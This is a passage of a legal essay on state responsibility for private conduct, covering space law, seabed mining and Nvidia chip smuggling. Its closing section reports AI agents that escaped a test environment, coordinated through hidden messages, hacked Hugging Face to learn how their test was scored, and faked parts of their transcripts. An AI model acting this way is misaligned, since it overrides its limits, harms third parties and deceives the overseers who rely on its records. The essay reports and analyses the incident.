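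Two NASA lawyers, Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, described the negotiations in a 1967 account quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). They wrote that the American draft had no such provision. The American delegate readily accepted the Soviet one but asked to replace "non-governmental bodies corporate" with "non-governmental entities". The Soviet delegate agreed, and the debate on the first two sentences ended there.

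The Soviet jurists Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov later explained the reasoning behind the draft. They said a state's decision to let companies into space was its internal affair, but other states should be able to deal with its government rather than with "private businessmen".

Neither side gave up much in the compromise at the time, because governments ran nearly everything in space. In 1980, only nine commercial telecommunications satellites were in service, according to Isnardi (2020), in *Problems with Enforcing International Space Law on Private Actors*. By 2025, commercial providers accounted for about 70 percent of launches, so a rule written when private activity was rare now applies to most launches.

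### Two readings of "national activities"

On the **traditional reading**, national activities include everything a state's companies do in space. The first sentence then replaces the general rules on attribution, so an accuser need not prove that the government gave instructions or had effective control. The accuser must still show that the company's conduct broke a rule that binds the state.

The **narrow reading** comes mainly from two legal scholars, Curtis Schmeichel and Steven Bartz. Schmeichel argues that "national activities" means activities of the nation, so a company's conduct counts only if the general rules attribute it to the state. He can point to Article II's ban on "national appropriation" of outer space, which many lawyers read as a limit on states, not on their citizens. Bartz adds that the word "national" appears only in the first sentence of Article VI. In his view, states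 must authorise and supervise private activities but are not responsible for the activities themselves.

The traditional reading is more convincing. If the first sentence covered only conduct that was already the state's, the words about non-governmental entities would add almost nothing. The drafting history and state practice also support the traditional reading. Bartz's argument assumes the treaty was carefully drafted, but the treaty refers to "international organizations" in one article and "international intergovernmental organizations" in another, apparently with the same meaning. Still, no international court has settled the question.

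In his Völkerrechtsblog article, the space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson expects both readings to produce similar results. A government is not allowed to authorise what the treaty forbids, and if it misses a forbidden activity, others can accuse it of poor supervision. He suggests that authorising and supervising a company could even make the company's conduct attributable to the state under the general rules.

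That last suggestion seems doubtful, because a licence for a lawful mission is not an instruction to do something else. Suppose a company with a licence for a scientific lander secretly tests a weapon on the Moon, after deceiving inspectors who did their job properly. Its state has broken the treaty on the traditional reading, but on the narrow reading the state has probably done everything required of it.

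### Swarm Technologies

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to test four communications satellites called SpaceBEEs, each measuring 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimetres. In April 2017 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they use radio. The FCC rejected the application on 12 December because it considered the satellites too small for the American space surveillance network to track reliably, which would make collisions harder to avoid. Wagner (2018), in *BEEs in Space*, notes that a private company later tracked them anyway.

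Swarm had already arranged a launch through Spaceflight, an American broker, which bought space on a rocket from the commercial arm of India's state space agency. The rocket carried the SpaceBEEs into orbit on 12 January 2018, a month after the refusal. According to The Space Review, Spaceflight apparently relied in good faith on what Swarm had told it. Spaceflight's president said he had always assumed people would not launch without the necessary approvals. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to put satellites in space without permission from any government regulator.

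On the traditional reading, Swarm's operation of the satellites counts as American conduct because the company was registered in California. But the treaty does not ban satellites that are hard to track. The best argument against the United States is that Swarm operated without the authorisation that the second sentence requires. The United States could answer that its law required a licence, and that the FCC had refused one and later punished the company.

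An accuser could reply that supervision has to be "continuing". Wagner asks whether the United States should have made sure Swarm did not go ahead after the refusal, and leaves the question open. A call to the broker in the month before the launch might have stopped it. But regulators reject many applications and cannot easily check on every applicant afterwards.

India's space agency is a state organ, so the launch itself was India's act under the general rules. India is also a launching state under Article VII, so it would have been liable if a SpaceBEE had damaged something on the ground, even if Swarm had deceived everyone involved. Wagner leaves open whether India was also an "appropriate" state, with a duty to ask for the American licence.

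As far as is publicly known, no government complained about the launch. Nobody had suffered damage, so states had little to gain from a claim. The lack of complaints therefore does not show that other states thought the United States had met its obligations.

The FCC suspended Swarm's next licence in March 2018, and in April it warned the industry against launching without permission. In that warning, the agency described licensing as an important part of how the United States meets its treaty obligations, according to Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space*. In December Swarm admitted the violations, agreed to pay $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. According to the FCC order, Swarm had disclosed the launch only after the agency discovered it.

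FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the sum was probably too small to deter anyone but expected the bad publicity to help (O'Rielly, in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). The FCC's power over future licences may have mattered more than either. Swarm needed these licences to sell its services in the United States, and the FCC had already granted it one for further satellites before the settlement.

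Isnardi argues that international space law is largely unenforceable against private actors and proposes an international regulator with its own court. Swarm's case only partly supports this argument. No international body could punish the company, but its own government could, though only after the satellites were in orbit.

In April 2024 the United States presented the penalty to the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee as an example of its enforcement. The slides, the FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, describe how Swarm broke American law but contain no admission that the launch was a breach by the United States.

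### Nauru's question about the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and treats its minerals as the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it also needs sponsorship from that state, and either state may refuse.

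In 2008 Nauru, a very small Pacific island state, sponsored an application by the company Nauru Ocean Resources. It then began to worry about the cost of an accident, and in 2010 it told the Authority that a state that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, while a sponsor of seabed mining could lose "more than it actually has". At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states have to do and when they are liable.

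The Chamber answered unanimously on 1 February 2011 in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The Convention gives a sponsor the "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, which requires the sponsor to make its best efforts, and did not attribute the company's conduct to the sponsor.

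The Chamber described what a sponsor has to do:

- It must pass laws and regulations and take administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making the company comply. These may include active supervision.
- It must keep the measures in force for as long as the company has a contract with the Authority, and review them as standards change.
- It must be stricter about riskier work, so commercial mining calls for more care than exploration.
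- It cannot rely only on a private contract with the company, because outsiders may be unable to read that contract and could not enforce it.

A sponsor also has direct obligations, such as helping the Authority control mining and taking precautions when the science is uncertain. Having good laws does not excuse a sponsor that breaks one of these obligations.

### Damage that nobody pays for

A sponsor is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duty and that failure caused the damage. The claimant has to prove the causal link, because the Chamber refused to presume it. The Chamber also rejected strict liability, which requires no fault, though some participants in the case had argued for it.

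Suppose a mining company causes $300 million of damage and can pay only $50 million. If the state sponsoring it had good laws and inspected the company properly, the state owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining $250 million. The state also owes nothing if it failed to inspect but an inspection would not have prevented the damage. The victims could recover the $250 million from the state only if its failure to inspect caused the damage.

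Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover any losses the company could not pay for. Others disagreed, and the Chamber found no basis for such a rule in the Convention. It also found that customary law did not make the sponsor liable, since a state that has met its obligations has done nothing wrong. It suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund to cover such losses.

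### Lax sponsors and American permits

The Chamber applied the same general duty to every sponsoring state, including developing countries. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get weaker controls. The Chamber warned that such sponsors "of convenience" would endanger the marine environment and the common heritage. It allowed one limited exception for the duty to take precautions, which depends partly on a state's capabilities.

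Equal standards help only if the sponsoring state has joined the Convention, and the United States never has. The Metals Company, a Canadian group that later acquired Nauru Ocean Resources, is seeking permission under a 1980 US law to mine in international waters. In August 2026 the US government published the company's application for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).

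The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, had not issued either one by 9 November 2026, when the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Conservation groups had sued in September over NOAA's certification of a Metals Company exploration application, alleging that the agency had withheld relevant material from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

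At least one other company, Deep Sea Minerals, is at an earlier stage of the same process. It announced in June that its application was in "substantial compliance" with the requirements (Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). The US government also awarded leases in November, but these cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), where the Authority's rules do not apply.

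If NOAA issues the permit, the decision will be an act of the United States, because NOAA is a state organ. A breach would be harder to prove, much as it was for Pakistan and the NPT. The United States has not accepted the Convention's mining rules, so an accuser would have to argue that the ban on mining without the Authority's approval has become customary law. The United States could answer that it has consistently claimed a right to license such mining, as its own law shows.

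Canada, unlike the United States, is a party to the Convention. Article 139 covers companies that a party's nationals effectively control, which could include the American subsidiary of a Canadian group. But the Chamber read the article as a duty of sponsoring states, on the assumption that no company could mine the Area without a sponsor. If the company mines with only an American permit, that assumption will be wrong, and Canada could argue that it has no duty because it sponsored nothing. Canada's critics would have a partial reply, because the paragraph of Article 139 that sets out the duty does not mention sponsorship, although the next paragraph, on liability, does.

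### Strict responsibility or a duty to ensure compliance

The two treaties give different results when a company breaks a rule. The table uses the traditional reading of Article VI.

| What happened | Outer space | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|
| The state supervised well, but the company hid a breach that caused damage | The state is responsible | Only the company is liable |
| Poor supervision led to the damage | The state is responsible | The state is liable for the damage |
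| Supervision was poor, but the damage would have happened anyway | The state is responsible | The state broke its duty but is not liable for the damage |
| Supervision was poor, and the company's breach caused no damage | The state is responsible | The state broke its duty but has no damage to compensate |

State responsibility is much easier to prove under Article VI because what officials knew or ordered does not matter. An accuser has to show what the company did, which rule this broke and which state the company belongs to. Company registers and launch records may be enough for the last point.

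Under the seabed rules, the accuser also has to show what the sponsoring state should have done. To get compensation, it must show that doing this would have prevented the damage. Weak enforcement is harder to prove than a missing law, as it is under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because much of the evidence is in the sponsoring state's own files.

**Incentives to supervise** are less one-sided. Under strict responsibility, a government gains from every measure that prevents breaches at a reasonable cost, and has a reason to refuse licences to companies it cannot control. Under the seabed rules, a sponsoring state avoids liability once it has taken reasonable measures, so it has little reason to do more. It may also put more effort into measures that look good on paper than into inspections.

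Strict responsibility can discourage a government from reporting what it finds. If it announces that one of its companies has broken the treaty, it supplies the main evidence against itself. By contrast, a seabed sponsor that finds and punishes a breach can use that record in its own defence. The FCC publicised Swarm's case even though Article VI may make the United States responsible. But no other state was making a claim, and an agency might be less open about a violation that had cost another country billions.

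States also have to accept the rule. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted broad responsibility for companies when hardly any operated in space. Nauru faced possible liability for a particular company and wanted to know how to limit its risk. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would already have large companies to protect, so they would probably bargain more like Nauru.

A limit on the amount owed might make strict rules easier to accept. The Chamber pointed out that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with such limits. A limit would protect a small state from ruin, but victims would still bear any loss above it unless a compensation fund covered it.

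## Nvidia chips smuggled to China

No treaty governs AI chips as treaties govern space and the seabed. People who smuggle Nvidia chips to China break American export controls, which China never agreed to uphold, so a Chinese ministry that bought smuggled chips would not be violating a treaty. The trade is still worth examining because prosecutors, journalists and researchers have gathered a lot of evidence about it. If an AI restraint agreement prohibited such purchases, an accuser would need the same kinds of evidence to show that China was responsible.

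### American rules and Chinese objections

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips for training AI models. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most powerful ones to China. The department refuses applications by default, with some exceptions, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a paper by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade.

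The rules have changed often. In April 2025 Washington extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, and then China restricted H20 imports, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the American controls had loosened again on paper. Reuters reports that President Donald Trump has moved to reverse his predecessor's controls, despite objections from critics who fear that China's military will benefit.

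Congress may limit this loosening. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill, would keep restrictions on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, according to McGuire in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. A Blackwell chip found in China in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence of smuggling than an older H200, which may have arrived with a licence.

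Since 19 November 2026, another American rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule also covers chips for large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies.

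China regards the controls as unlawful. In December 2022 it opened a dispute over them at the World Trade Organization, accusing the United States of breaking a treaty. It also objects to the use of American law against Chinese companies, as it did over Dandong Hongxiang. Selling the restricted chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, but that would be no defence if China had promised in a treaty to stop the trade.

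### How many chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. Its 90 percent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It arrived at these figures by combining two estimates:

- **Diversion:** Epoch AI listed the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, made a deduction for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
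- **Resale:** It multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

Epoch AI gave the diversion estimate more weight because indictments often include specific quantities.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the diversion estimate. Epoch AI assumed that outsiders had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent (one of its notes gives 10 to 60). It based the rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smugglers may be much easier or harder to catch than tax evaders. The resale estimate is no firmer. For that, Epoch AI assumed there were between 20 and 200 dealers in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year in normal periods. The two results roughly agree, but ranges this wide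 were likely to overlap anyway.

The documented total is much smaller, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for nearly nine-tenths of it, and both were unproven allegations when Epoch AI published the figures in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, the true total could be lower, because some of the chips may never have reached China, or higher, because other smuggling has not been discovered.

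The scale of the trade is relevant to whether the Chinese government knew about it, but can't show that the government ordered any of it. Evidence of that would have to come from individual cases.

### The traders in Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 American prosecutors announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling that October. They used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

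Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, The Wire China reports, but according to Epoch AI's reading of the plea agreement, 1,776 are believed to have reached China. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer that lied about its identity, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

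More than $50 million of the money came from China. Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor for southern Texas, said that the transfers came from companies and individuals, including a logistics company in Hong Kong, and that Hao Global was a shell with almost no assets (KEDT, a Texas public radio station, 2025). Hsu reportedly received the payments through banks in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore (CyberScoop).

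Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who were both in custody when the Justice Department announced the case. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, SANDKYAN. Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Prosecutors say both men conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company.

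None of these people or companies appears to be a Chinese state organ, and when prosecutors announced the charges, they did not allege that an official had instructed any of them. On the published evidence, these were private smugglers supplying commercial buyers. The money came from China, but that doesn't change this conclusion, because most money in China does not belong to the government.

The contract between the Hong Kong company and its customer would be better evidence of whether China is responsible than anything the traders signed. If the customer was a state laboratory that told the logistics company how to disguise the chips, the smuggling might count as China's act. If it was a private company buying for its own data centre, China would at most have failed to stop the smuggling. Hsu could testify about the people who paid him, but he may never have known who the chips were for.

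### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office called Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme as follows:

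1. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call "Company-1", ordered servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to buyers in China.

Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, the only period for which they give a specific figure. They say most of the other servers went there too, but Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that only half did.

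Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and ordered audits. Prosecutors say the defendants responded with a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space. They also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, which an inspector could have detected by trying to switch one on. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas, and prosecutors say the two men used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers.

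Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it much harder to dispute that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw and Chang or confirm every figure in the indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the three men deceived it.

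The published allegations cover how the servers left the legal supply chain but contain very little about who received them. They include brokers with customers in China, but no accusation against any Chinese official or agency. For now, the defendants appear to be private smugglers working for profit, much like Khan's suppliers.

The missing information may well exist. Prosecutors say the conspirators used encrypted messages to discuss where in China each delivery should go. The delivery addresses could show whether the servers went to an army base, a state institute or a private company's data centre. Sun and the other broker could explain who chose them. American prosecutors don't need this information to convict, since exporting the servers without a licence was a crime whoever the buyer was.

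### Universities, institutes and the army

The best evidence of Chinese state involvement concerns the buyers, and much of it is public. C4ADS (2026) reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It found the purchases in Chinese government procurement records, often as part of much larger orders.

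One buyer was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-owned institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It awarded a contract for four A100 chips for a "refined communications management platform", according to the documents. The supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, belongs to the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when C4ADS checked in June 2026.

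An accuser would first have to establish whether CAICT is part of the ministry or a separate body that the state owns. If it is part of the ministry, the purchase was an act of China. If it is separate, the accuser would need proof that the ministry told it to buy the chips or gave it public powers that the purchase served. The institute's charter, its budget and the rules for appointing its director would probably be enough to establish its status, and they should be much easier to obtain than secret orders.

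The contract doesn't prove that anyone smuggled these four chips. The United States has restricted the A100 since October 2022, but Nvidia had sold it in China before then, so the supplier could have had old stock. Serial numbers would show when and where Nvidia first sold the chips.

The universities are weaker examples. C4ADS says that most of the buyers have ties to the government or the defence industry, but ties alone do not make a buyer's conduct attributable to the state. A university hospital that buys a server for medical research is not exercising governmental authority. Some of the documents also do not record a completed purchase. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, had only invited bids for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards, which it wanted for controlling a container terminal remotely.

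The Chinese army, by contrast, is clearly part of the state. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a business-data platform, and identified 374 companies in the supply network. Military units tried to get Nvidia hardware about 500 times between 2019 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The units came from nearly every branch, and some work on simulations of nuclear explosions.

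A purchase by one of these units would be China's own act. But a notice that a unit wants a chip doesn't prove that the chip was delivered, and the records begin three years before the American controls. An accuser would still need signed contracts, delivery receipts and payments from after a treaty became binding on China.

The wording of the treaty would matter just as much. If it prohibited states from *acquiring* the chips, showing that a military unit had received them would be enough to prove a breach. If it prohibited only *smuggling*, the accuser would have to show that the unit had told the supplier to bring the chips in illegally, because the supplier could have acted on his own initiative and then sold them to the army, much as i-Soon allegedly sold stolen data to Chinese ministries.

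The 56 chips that C4ADS found are also a negligible fraction of Epoch AI's estimate, although C4ADS says its searches almost certainly missed many more. These records could prove that state bodies took part in the trade, but not that the state was behind most of it.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that rents out computing power. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 chips, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of the chips at Megaspeed's sites.

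Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 in its documented total, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted anything. Missing chips might be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. That shows careless planning or something worse, but those chips had not gone to China.

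The company has clear Chinese connections. It grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, as The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes. Its chief executive is a Singaporean who lives in Shanghai, according to the senator's letter. McGuire, citing the same newspaper, sets out the events of late 2023:

- In October the United States barred unlicensed sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated.
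- About three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly registered Singapore company.
- Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to becoming Megaspeed's main customer, and Megaspeed received billions of dollars in financing. Benzinga reports that an investment firm alleges Alibaba secretly provided the money, but the firm profits if Nvidia's share price falls. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

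American investigators care about ownership because the export rules depend on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. If Megaspeed turned out to be Chinese, many of its imports may have been illegal under American law. But a private Chinese owner would not make the Chinese state responsible for Megaspeed's conduct, and neither would a state-owned one unless the government had used its ownership to direct the purchases.

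Alice Huang herself could be a more direct link to the state. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that she has connections to Chinese intelligence, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. If she bought chips on an intelligence officer's orders, the purchases would be China's acts, but no published evidence shows such an order.

The share-transfer papers and loan agreements from 2023 could show who owned and financed Megaspeed, and the company's executives could explain who decided what to buy. Investigators could try to trace the missing chips by comparing serial numbers with shipping records. They would need messages between Megaspeed's managers and Chinese officials, if any exist, to establish whether China directed the company.

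### Nvidia's account

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

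Huang defended Nvidia mostly by describing what the company had believed. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in some of the boxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public when he said earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China, and he replied, "It was not a lie."

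The testimony is weak evidence about Megaspeed because Jensen Huang had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang and Nvidia profited from the sales. He also said he had not believed that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, but she is unlikely to have told him if she was. McGuire complains that Jensen Huang would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire also points out that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers after June 2025, possibly including the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions.

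Nvidia may have better evidence in its records. The testimony mentions Fleet Intelligence, a system Nvidia developed to help detect smuggling by locating its chips. Location data would help with technical attribution, since it could show that a missing chip was in a particular building in China. An accuser would still have to find out who used the building and whether an official had arranged the delivery.

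### Does China tolerate the trade?

Chip dealers in China have operated fairly openly. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, according to Epoch AI's survey of the reporting. One seller handled almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025.

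Many dealers advertise online and state institutes publish their own tenders, so the government would find it hard to deny knowing about the trade. A court could infer knowledge from this evidence, as in *Corfu Channel*, but not that officials controlled the dealers.

Most of the dealers are therefore best described as tolerated, although that word usually implies that a government is overlooking an offence, and selling the chips is not an offence in China. If China joined an agreement that required it to prevent such sales, its present law would put it in breach almost immediately, just as West Germany's criminal code would have put that country in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

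China could hardly argue that it had no means to act, since it restricted H20 imports in 2025. But that does not prove it could end the smuggling, because a customs service can stop declared shipments of one legal product much more easily than mislabelled boxes. The most useful documents would be instructions to customs officers, because an order to let certain shipments through would be an act of the state. China could then be accused of participating directly in the smuggling rather than of negligence.

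### The transit states and the United States

In publicly described cases, the chips usually pass through other countries before they reach China. C4ADS traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. In October 2026 prosecutors announced charges against Greg Lui, a California dealer, for allegedly sending more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. The indictment alleges that his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months of 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another alleged route, through Thailand.

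Nothing in these accounts suggests that the governments of the transit countries directed the traders. Their customs officers are state organs, but an officer who clears a crate because of a false declaration has not joined in the smuggling. These states have no general duty to enforce American law. If a treaty required them to stop the trade, the main evidence would be their customs files and any American warnings that named a company. The dates of the warnings would show how long a government had known before it acted, as the date of the tip from Moscow did in the Rabta affair.

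Some of the governments can cite steps they have taken. Malaysia's trade ministry told the *New York Times* that it had strengthened its oversight of AI chip exports, while Singapore's home affairs ministry declined to comment to the newspaper. Senator Cotton's letter mentions a crackdown by Malaysian and Singaporean officials in 2025. The November 2026 licence rule lets the United States pressure buyers in both countries without accusing either government. Singapore was still reviewing the rule when it came out, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

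**The United States** would have the most to explain if a treaty obliged exporting countries to keep chips out of China. Nvidia and Super Micro are private companies, so their sales are not acts of the state, but the government's supervision of the companies is. The government could point to its inspections, prosecutions and the guilty pleas. Critics could answer that affiliates of Chinese companies in the United States can buy the chips without a licence, a gap that McGuire says is still open. They could also ask why charges in the Super Micro case came so long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Company-1, a delay that Epoch AI mentions.

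American senators are already asking similar questions. Warren said in her opening statement that one of the main issues was "why our government let him do that", meaning Jensen Huang's sales (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His testimony and his department's licensing files could show when American officials learned of the diversion and what they did about it. A foreign accuser could not force the Commerce Department to produce those files, and nobody outside China has a comparable way to question the officials who run Chinese customs.

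## AI companies and their foreign subsidiaries

AI developers are easier to identify than chip smugglers, and their governments take a much closer interest in them. But published evidence does not show that a government gave the orders in any of the three cases below, so the companies' actions cannot be assumed to be their governments' own. Whether a state would be responsible therefore depends mostly on what it had promised to prevent.

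### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a New York-based platform for sharing AI models. The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

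OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises, and METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

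Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI or any government official told them to do it.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers had to rely on AI agents for much of their analysis, though the agents were often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact what was published. The researchers found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the team checked. In a dispute between states, an accuser could object that the company held the main record of the attack and that some of the attackers had learned to alter it.

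### Would the United States have been in breach?

If a treaty against AI agents breaking into other people's computers had said only that "no party shall" carry out such an attack, the United States would probably not have been in breach. OpenAI is a private company that was running its own experiment, and no official is known to have directed it.

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's text covers the conduct of a "person or group of persons", which does not include software such as the agents. No court has yet decided such a case, but a tribunal would probably look instead at the people who launched the test and kept it running. If a military laboratory had run it, the United States could hardly have escaped responsibility by saying that the agents had exceeded their instructions, since running the test would itself have been an act of the state.

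If the treaty had required governments to take reasonable steps to prevent such attacks, the dispute would be about what officials knew and did before 8 July. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, which its researchers did not investigate. An accuser would want to know whether OpenAI had reported them to any agency and, if not, why the law allowed that. If the United States had made the stricter promise that no such attack would come from its territory, it would have been in breach on 11 July, whatever it knew.

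On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court. He alleges that its practices are a public nuisance, and he wants a judge to order the company to change them and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and published reports, according to Boone.

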